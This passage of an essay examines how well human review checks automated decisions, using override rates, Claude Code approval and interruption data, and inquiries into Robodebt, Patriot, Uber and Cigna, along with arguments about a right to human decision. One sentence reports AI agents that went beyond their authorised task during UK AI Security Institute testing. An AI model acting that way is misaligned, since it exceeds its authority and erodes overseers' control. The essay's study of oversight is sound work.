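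Counsellors accepted more than 99% of the profiling tool's results, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with it. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change.

Counsellors also influenced the computer's result through the answers they entered. The score came from 24 questions. The software took eight answers from existing records, and counsellors entered the rest by fitting what people told them into a list of options. One question was about what made it difficult for the person to find work, and none of its 22 answers mentioned homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automated scoring would have given. Sztandar-Sztanderska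 and Zieleńska point out that the computer system did not show these judgements, because it recorded a change only when a counsellor altered the final result.

A system that reports its own uncertainty would have the same weakness if it relied on answers like these. If a counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless applicant, the software would calculate both the profile and its confidence from a false statement.

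In later work, one of the same researchers, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), places less emphasis on the individual reviewer's attention. She argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems. In her study of the Polish tool, she finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology also determine whether frontline staff can oversee it. Greater attention, for example, would not have reduced a counsellor's caseload of 234 clients.

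Counsellors could change any single result but not the scoring rules, and people outside the job centres eventually ended the system. Panoptykon, a digital-rights foundation, went to court to obtain the rules, and Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then proposed to abolish it by December 2019.

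### What an override rate measures

A low override rate can mean that the system is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. In the invented figures below, each reviewer looks at 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and an override replaces the system's answer.

| System and reviewer | Errors by the system | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
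| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 1 | 108 |
| Poor system, skilled reviewer with little time | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Good system, overactive reviewer | 10 | 100 | 5 | 100 |

The first three reviewers all have an override rate of 1%, close to the Polish figure, but they leave between 2 and 108 errors. The fourth has a rate of 10% and leaves ten times as many errors as the system made alone, even though the higher rate might look like vigorous oversight.

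To tell these cases apart, an organisation has to know what share of the overrides were right and how many of the accepted decisions were wrong, and override logs contain neither figure. The lender can learn part of this from later repayments, but only for the loans it makes, so an officer whose overrides are mostly refusals could be wrong for years without leaving any evidence.

The override rate is somewhat more informative when a system reports its uncertainty. Suppose the software's average confidence on the 80 escalated files is 70%, and past outcomes show that this figure is well calibrated. The software is then wrong on about 24 files. An officer who judges 90% of the files correctly, whether or not the software is right, will override about 22 of those 24 and mistakenly override about 6 of the other 56, for a total of about 28 overrides a week. If the officer overrides only one, either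 the software has become more accurate than it reports or the officer has started to follow it. The manager would have reason to look into both possibilities.

An override rate far from the expected one is a warning, but a rate close to it does not show that the officer overrode the right files. An officer who overrode 28 files at random would have the expected rate and do a great deal of harm. The check cannot be used on the 920 files that the software does not escalate, because nobody reviews them and their override rate is zero by design.

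### Approvals and interruptions in work with coding agents

Software developers now supervise AI agents that take many small actions in a row, so a developer can have dozens of chances to object during a single task. In one such agent, Claude Code, Anthropic's language model Claude edits files and runs commands. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action. Users could also turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking, and could interrupt it at any time.

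Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

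Anthropic interprets this as people supervising differently rather than less. Newcomers approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for the lender, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This is plausible, but the data also fit less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input, as Anthropic acknowledges, and some early approvals reflect the default settings. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of beginners, many of whom may have stopped using the product.

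Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore cannot show whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes than they would have caught by approving each step.

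Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the result.

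The stated reasons for stopping support that caution. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Such questions help establish what the user wants, but they don't warn that the work may be faulty. An agent can also ask more often on hard tasks without being able to tell which ones it will get wrong, and the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were not much better than chance at predicting their own failures.

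Questions from the agent may matter most on complex tasks, where people are less often involved. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Claude itself was that classifier, labeling task complexity, human involvement and the reasons work stopped. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, a requirement that would make the product slower to use. Nobody outside the company has the records needed to repeat the analysis. The figures also come mostly from programming, where users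 can often run the result to see whether it works.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Users whom Claude rated as experts delegated more, with each instruction leading to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for novices. When a session ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success that the records could confirm, compared with 4% of novices'. Part of the link between expertise and success may result from how expertise was measured, because Claude rated it partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

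The same division appears in what Claude Code users refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic thinks many people approve the individual requests by reflex, though it accepts that most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The 97% approval rate, like the Polish figure, is compatible with either explanation. The plan rejections are more informative because they show that people who seldom object to single commands often object to larger proposals. However, users may reject a sound plan just because they prefer another approach.

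Anthropic cites the 97% figure and its own experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, to argue that an automated check should replace user approval. In August 2026 it made this check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

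### Loss of skill

A person can override a system well only if they could have made a reasonable decision without it. The call workers in Allegheny County had learned their job before the risk score was introduced, and the data on them end 17 months after that, in December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started later, and never made these decisions unaided, would have corrected the faulty scores as well, but they cannot tell from these data.

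In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on assistance that gave them direct answers than on assistance that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

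Such a result may also have more to do with attention than with skill. A warning can get people checking again, but it does not help those who have forgotten how to check or never learned. Override records do not distinguish a lack of attention from a lack of skill. If the lender's officer overrides fewer files each year, the software may have improved, the officer may have come to trust it more, or the officer may no longer be able to see what is wrong with a file.

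To measure skill, researchers have to take the software away and see how well people do without it. Readers can find this kind of evidence in research on how well endoscopists, who examine the digestive tract with a camera, detect abnormalities unaided after using AI routinely, and in the replies to that research. Researchers who compare performance before and after AI arrived also have to rule out other changes over the same period, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, before attributing a decline to lost skill.

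## Accident reports and public inquiries

Override records cover thousands of decisions but seldom show why someone let a particular mistake through. Accident investigators and public inquiries start from a known failure and reconstruct what the system registered, what people could see and how long they had. People had very different roles in the four cases below. Nobody checked individual debts in an Australian welfare scheme, a missile crew had about a minute to act, a test driver's only job was to watch the road, and doctors at a health insurer had to sign every refusal. In each case it matters whether the software could have reported doubt about the harmful decision, and whether anyone had the time, information and authority to stop it.

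### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using software to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Information Age explains that the department compared the income recipients had to report every fortnight with tax office data. Where the tax data gave only a yearly total, the software spread it evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging. Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches before the department claimed a debt. The scheme removed that check and left recipients to show that the average was wrong.

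In a simplified example with invented figures, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student receives it for 13 fortnights in which she earns nothing, then leaves the benefit and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She was entitled to all of the $6,500 she received. But the software averages her yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only $50. It calculates that she should have received $650 and owes $5,850.

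The same calculation would be right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it, because both people have the same yearly total. An expert who reported to the later inquiry writes in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without regular full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

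Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people by November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, began in 2022. A summary of its report states that income averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

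The software could have used simple arithmetic to report doubt. Based on her yearly total alone, the student could owe anything from nothing, if she earned all the money after leaving the benefit, to the full $6,500, if she earned it all while receiving the benefit. Calculating this range would have given the program good reason to escalate her file. If it had checked only whether it had averaged correctly, it would have reported full confidence, because the division was right every time. No estimate of accuracy would have shown whether the debts were lawful.

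Some people reviewed individual Robodebt debts and decided them correctly. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The tribunals could correct the debts that people brought to them, but the department kept using the same method for everyone else. Similarly, the Polish job-centre counsellors could change one person's profile but not the scoring rules. Robodebt needed someone with authority over the whole system to act on what the reviewers had found.

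### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot surface-to-air missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The batteries' software had classified the aircraft as attacking missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

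The missile crew that shot down a British Tornado bomber had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004). The computers' conclusions appeared as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon that means "missile" doesn't show an operator how close the software came to classifying the object as an aircraft.

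The Defense Science Board thought the automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, which had nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software recognised every missile and mistook an aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, a missile warning would be right 99.99% of the time in a battle with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, the software would give nine true warnings and about four false ones, so a warning would be right only about 69% of the time.

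Software calibrated for the first situation would therefore have reported almost no uncertainty in the second. Anyone who knew how few missiles Iraq was firing could have foreseen this distribution shift, even if the software could not detect it.

The Patriot crews had little independent information. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the links between batteries and other air-defence systems were weak. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would help if they also had better information, but a crew that sees only the software's icon has little basis for a veto, however much time it has. More human control could also be dangerous in a heavy attack. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight engagements as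 successes and the ninth as a probable success.

A commander could have reduced the danger before any aircraft appeared on the screen by setting stricter rules for opening fire. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. He argued that if the Patriot could not tell aircraft from missiles, it needed much more restrictive rules. Crews would then not have had to work out in a minute what people already knew about the war.

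### The Uber test car

In March 2018 an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

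| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the classification to an unknown object |
| 4.2 | Changed it back to a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
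| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the driver to act during that second but did not alert her when the delay began.

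The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The software repeatedly changed its classification of the object, which was a usable sign of uncertainty about what the object was. But until the last second and a half, it treated the object as out of the car's way. A warning might have led the driver to take over. Earlier on the same trip, the driver took control three seconds after the system signaled that it was about to disengage.

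The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in time if somebody had braked as hard as possible within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. If an alert had sounded at the first change of classification, 0.4 seconds after detection, and the driver had again taken three seconds, she would have braked with a tenth of a second to spare. She would have been too late if it had sounded only when the software settled on "bicycle". She might also have taken longer to brake hard for a hazard she had not yet seen than to take control in an ordinary handover.

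An alert that early could have caused false alarms, because the software may often have reclassified harmless objects too. A driver who heard a warning for each of them might have learned to ignore the sound. The NTSB's reconstruction follows only one object, which turned out to matter, so it cannot show where the threshold should have been.

Unlike the Patriot crews, the driver had what she needed to intervene. Street lights lit the road, nothing blocked her view, and touching the brake or the wheel would have given her control at once. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She had completed the route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a system that rarely fails. This agrees with the laboratory findings on vigilance.

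Uber had also removed other protections. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. It switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. A second automatic system with different weaknesses might have protected the pedestrian better than a more detailed confidence report to a driver who was not looking.

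### Batch denials at Cigna

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), reporters for the American news organisation ProPublica, found that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment for medical care in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

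At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours at the loan officer's pace of six minutes a file. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, which would have taken about 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so the average is consistent with a lawsuit, reported by the Associated Press (2023), that describes doctors signing off on large batches.

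Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it had created the system, called PXDX, to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. A spokesperson also told Becker's that the company "categorically" disagreed with the description of its process (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

Patients filed the class action in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna broke a state law requiring individual review. The case was still at the pleading stage in June 2024, when the plaintiffs filed their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024). The complaint repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds from ProPublica's reporting.

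PXDX is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna says it automatically approves a claim when the diagnosis codes are correct for the procedure. A mismatch may mean that the patient did not need the test, that a clerk entered the wrong code, or that the patient's condition was unusual. A mismatch could therefore serve as a crude signal of doubt and a reason to open the file. If the reporting is right, Cigna's doctors instead treated it as sufficient reason to refuse the claim.

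Better self-assessment by the software would have changed little under that arrangement. Even if the software had attached an accurate confidence figure to every claim and sent the doubtful ones to a doctor, the doctor would still have signed them in a batch. The doctors had the authority to approve claims and access to patients' files, but they exercised no oversight because they apparently lacked the time to use the files and were not expected to.

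### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and those who built or managed it.

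One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

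We can test the idea on the four cases by comparing what the nearest person could have done with where official bodies, or the plaintiffs, placed responsibility.

| Case | Nearest person | What that person could have done | Who or what the finding or lawsuit holds responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The recipient, since no official checked each debt | Dispute the debt | The government |
| Patriot | The battery's crew | Hold fire, with about a minute and poor information | Identification equipment, communications and the operating procedure |
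| Uber | The safety driver | Brake or steer, if she was watching | The driver first, then the company and others |
| Cigna | The doctor who signed | Open the file, if given time | The company |

The Uber crash is the closest fit. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, and that the company's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed. Elish, writing while the driver faced possible criminal charges, uses the crash to introduce her argument. But her definition concerns people with limited control, and this driver could probably have prevented the death, so blaming the driver was more justified than blaming someone misled by a gauge. It is fairer to criticize the NTSB for ranking the company's failures below the driver's, since Uber had chosen to depend on one person's attention and had the means to check it.

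The Patriot case goes against the prediction. US Central Command blamed a faulty identification device on the Tornado and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Blaming the device also drew attention away from the Patriot's software.

The Robodebt scheme had no operator to blame, and the error fell on the recipients, who had to answer for debts they did not owe. The Royal Commission found that the scheme made many of them "feel like criminals". Elish's concept, which concerns operators, would have to be extended to cover the people a system makes decisions about. The defendants in the Cigna lawsuit are two Cigna companies. The doctors' signatures may have served to let the company treat an automated result as a medical judgement, rather than to absorb blame.

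Blame therefore falls on the nearest operator in some cases but not in all. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, and these four may make it look rarer than it is. Long official inquiries look for causes in management and design, whereas Elish drew much of her evidence from news coverage in the first weeks after an accident. An organisation that handles a failure internally may have less reason to look beyond the employee who approved the decision.

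### Why inquiries mostly find failures

Investigators seldom examine a decision that a reviewer corrected in time. Suppose reviewers at one organisation stop 95 of every 100 harmful decisions and reviewers at another stop only 5. If each harm leads to an inquiry, investigators will write 5 reports about the first organisation and 95 about the second. Human review will have failed in all 100 cases, so a reader who has only the reports might conclude that review is useless at both organisations.

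The public summary on the Patriot reports two mistaken firings but not how often, if ever, crews held fire because they recognised a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much protection the crews provided. Accident reports can show how a particular safeguard failed, and sometimes what would have prevented a particular death, but not how often human oversight succeeds.

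Successful interventions are occasionally investigated too. *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of agents that went beyond their authorised task during testing, describes a human maintainer of a software project who refused an agent's harmful contribution. Organisations could also record successful interventions routinely. After a driver took over from Uber's system, a tablet in the car showed two buttons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. By checking such entries against the car's video, a company could count the accidents its drivers had probably prevented alongside those that happened.

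## Reasons for human decision that do not rest on accuracy

Suppose the lender's software improves until it is right on 97% of applications, does better than the loan officer on every kind of file, and reports perfectly calibrated confidence. An officer who overrode it would then usually make things worse, so there would be little reason to have officers review its decisions to catch errors. The software would still decide 30 of every 1,000 applications wrongly. There are several arguments that applicants are owed something accuracy cannot provide, and some apply even when the decision is right.

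### Who answers for a mistake

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between courses of action. With ordinary products, the instructions for use determine who has control. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

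Matthias argues that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap, and it arises with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings in use. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to improve.

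Perfect calibration does not settle who is responsible for a system's errors. Matthias argues that the statistic that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not help to determine who is responsible when one fails. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that the lender's software is wrong 3% of the time still does not know who is accountable for the decision to refuse her a loan.

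The usual reply is that an institution can answer for a machine's error even if nobody could have predicted that particular error. Good calibration strengthens this reply, because a lender that knows to expect 30 wrong decisions in every 1,000 has chosen to accept them and can't claim to be surprised. It can explain a wrongly refused loan, reverse the decision and pay for the harm. Matthias himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky product without proper warnings.

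When an AI system decides a loan application, the institution cannot point to a person who made that particular choice and whom the applicant could fairly resent for it. This probably matters little to the applicant, who mainly wants the money. But a family whose relative was killed by an automated weapon may reasonably feel that compensation and a revised procedure are not enough.

By Matthias's standard, a reviewer assigned to every decision would have enough control to be held responsible only if they had the time and information to disagree. A reviewer without them has no more control than anyone else and may just take the blame, as Elish warned. Matthias adds that requiring an expert to check each result does not work when the machine is there to make up for a shortage of experts, as with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. Accountability is therefore a good reason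 to name people who must answer for the system, but a much weaker reason to have a person decide each case.

### A reason the software cannot take in

A loan applicant missed three payments last year because she was in hospital, but the lender's software has no field for the reason. It gives her a 20% chance of repaying and refuses the loan. If its confidence is perfectly calibrated, 20 of every 100 applicants with that score would have repaid, and she may well be one of them. She can therefore object that the decision ignored her hospital stay without disputing anything the lender says about the software's accuracy.

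Suppose an officer now listens to all 100 of these applicants and finds the explanations persuasive from 10 of the 20 who would repay and some of the 80 who would default.

| | Good borrowers refused | Bad loans approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody listens | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The officer checks explanations carefully | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| The officer is easily persuaded | 10 | 15 | 25 |

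In the second row, hearing people out improves accuracy, so the argument for it is still about errors. In the third row, the hearings left the lender with more wrong decisions than before, so we can use that case to test whether someone believes in a right to be heard for its own sake. Someone who does will say that the applicant was owed a hearing there too.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging such claims by individualization, uncertainty and harm. The lender would ask how closely the rule fits the applicant's circumstances, how uncertain its result is, and how badly a mistake would hurt her. A calibrated confidence figure helps the lender assess only the uncertainty.

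Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more broadly that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted and leave out qualitative facts, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, "Is this person a good risk?" becomes "How often do people with these numbers default?" They also think that people often review an algorithm's output badly. Their argument therefore supports having a person decide from the start, but gives little support to adding a human reviewer at the end.

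*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, makes the most thorough case against a right to a human hearing. Huq considers governments that use software to hand out benefits or burdens. He discusses the hard case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

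Huq does not deny that the refusal was troubling, but he doubts that a general right to human review would help. People with bad cases will appeal along with people like Catherine Taylor, and officials have no easy way to tell them apart. The people who appeal may also be those who are richer or better informed, rather than those who were wrongly treated. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in to them, the appeals create more errors than they correct.

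He also considers allowing appeals only to people whose scores fall just beyond the cut-off, which is close to what an escalation threshold does. He rejects this for the same reasons and two more. First, if the law lists in advance the facts that count, a new fact makes no difference, however sympathetic the listener. Second, if the software ignores a fact that should count, he would rather add that fact to the software than correct one case at a time.

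Adding a field for illness, as that last reply suggests, is good advice for the lender, but it helps next year's applicants and does little for the woman who was in hospital. Huq accepts this consequence and points out that criminal trials, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But courts usually still have some procedure for a convicted person who has new evidence. Huq's argument does not seem to rule out a similarly narrow right to present a relevant fact that the lender can check and that its software never received.

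It is less clear whether a human has to receive the fact. A language model can read a letter about a stay in hospital, so software that accepts such letters has the information. The remaining objection is the feeling that being considered by a program isn't being heard, which Huq calls something close to an aesthetic preference. Some people would rather explain a debt to a machine than to a hurried official who has power over them, and Huq observes that such an interview can itself be humiliating.

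### Group statistics and evidence about one person

A calibrated probability may be the wrong sort of evidence altogether for one kind of decision. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, is 90% confident that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. The owner's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it would have been the same if the screen had been another colour at that moment, whereas the friend's belief would have changed.

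Statistics about similar borrowers are a reasonable guide when a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay. It is harder to justify accusing her of forging her payslips because 90% of applications like hers turn out to be fraudulent, since the lender would accuse her whether or not she had forged anything. If honest people are treated the same as dishonest ones who resemble them on paper, honesty protects them less and the penalty deters less.

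Huq gives this argument limited scope. He says that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the accused person's, and that most official uses of such software are predictions. He also notes that machines can use evidence about the individual and people can rely on generalisations. The lender's software, for example, could check the payslip with the employer. The argument therefore supports a rule about what evidence can justify an accusation, and that rule should apply just as strictly to human officers.

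### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, however good software becomes. A juror who convicts someone lives under the same law and could one day be tried under it. This gives the juror a "there but for the grace of god" perspective and makes the verdict an act of self-government. They say, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants, since a machine is not subject to the law it applies.

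They claim that this explains some central features of the jury and is among the best reasons to keep it, but not that it is why juries first arose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that being open to judgment makes mercy easier, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other means. One such end is to prevent the carelessness or oppression that might arise if human judges were exempt from the law they apply to others. A machine has no privileges to protect, so it may not need this safeguard. This reply works against the part of the argument about how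 judges behave, but less well against the claim about self-government, which concerns who is entitled to judge.

Huq argues that mercy is a poor foundation for a right to a human decision, because it is a discretionary gift that nobody has a right to and is increasingly rare in American criminal justice. That is true of an individual defendant's claim, but a society could still decide to keep officials who can show mercy without promising it to anyone.

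The argument is strongest in criminal punishment, where a verdict condemns someone in the name of the community. It has little force elsewhere. Nobody thinks that being able to get cancer makes a radiologist better at reading mammograms or more entitled to read them. A loan officer may need a loan some day, but refusing one is a commercial judgement and does not condemn the applicant.

### Control without approving each decision

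The demand for "meaningful human control" arose in discussions of autonomous weapons, and the phrase stayed vague until philosophers tried to define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does. The second is that it must be possible to trace the system's outcomes to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

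Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and a person's approval does not satisfy them. If the reporting on Cigna is right, a doctor signed every refusal, but the process did not respond to the reason that should have counted, the patient's medical need. A car's automatic emergency brake can meet both conditions even though nobody has time to approve each use. It responds to the reason people want it, and engineers who understand it are responsible for its settings.

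Even a perfectly calibrated system can fail the tracking condition, as software does when it has learned to copy a lender's unfair refusals.

Tracing is the harder condition to apply. Matthias would say that nobody understands machines that keep learning well enough to meet it. A sensible reply is that the responsible person need not predict each output, as long as they know what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what happens to people when it does. But an organisation could then meet the condition on paper by nominating someone. Tracking has a similar gap, because the lender and the applicant have different reasons and the theory needs a further principle to determine whose count. Even so, the two conditions describe fairly well what human command should achieve and explain why a signature at the end of the process may achieve none of it.

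### A right to a better machine

Huq ends by proposing a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "calibrated" to mean more than a match between confidence and success. At a minimum, the system must not depend on flawed training data and must meet the industry's normal performance standards. It should also respect privacy, equality and due process (the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure). Huq admits that much of this still needs working out.

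Huq's case rests partly on the effects of human discretion across many cases. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences in sentencing between judges then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq also cites research in which probation officers made a risk-assessment tool's predictions less accurate by adjusting its results.

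The sentencing example is less decisive than it looks, because two judges who give different sentences may both be responding to real differences that the guidelines ignored. Huq concedes that disparity alone does not prove a fault. Applying a bad rule consistently also spreads the harm, since prejudiced software harms everyone it assesses rather than only one loan officer's applicants. Huq answers that engineers can repair software centrally, which is much easier than reforming hundreds of officials one by one. He is right about the engineering, but in the Robodebt scheme the government resisted a simple repair for years.

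Human decision also causes delay, which can itself be unjust. If two loan officers each work 40 hours a week and spend six minutes on a file, they can decide 800 of the lender's 1,000 weekly applications, so the queue grows by 200 files a week. After ten weeks, a new applicant waits two and a half weeks for a decision. Such a delay is a nuisance for a business loan applicant, but for someone who needs emergency housing, a fair hearing next month may be worth less than a slightly worse decision today.

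Even Huq, who proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine, does not want machines to decide everything. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, decisions for which there is too little data, and decisions that depend on something nobody can define for the software to predict, such as a teacher's contribution to a class. These exclusions cover much of what courts do. A refused applicant also cannot tell from her own case whether the software is sound, so the right means little unless somebody else can inspect the software and compel the organisation to fix it.

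### What affected people want

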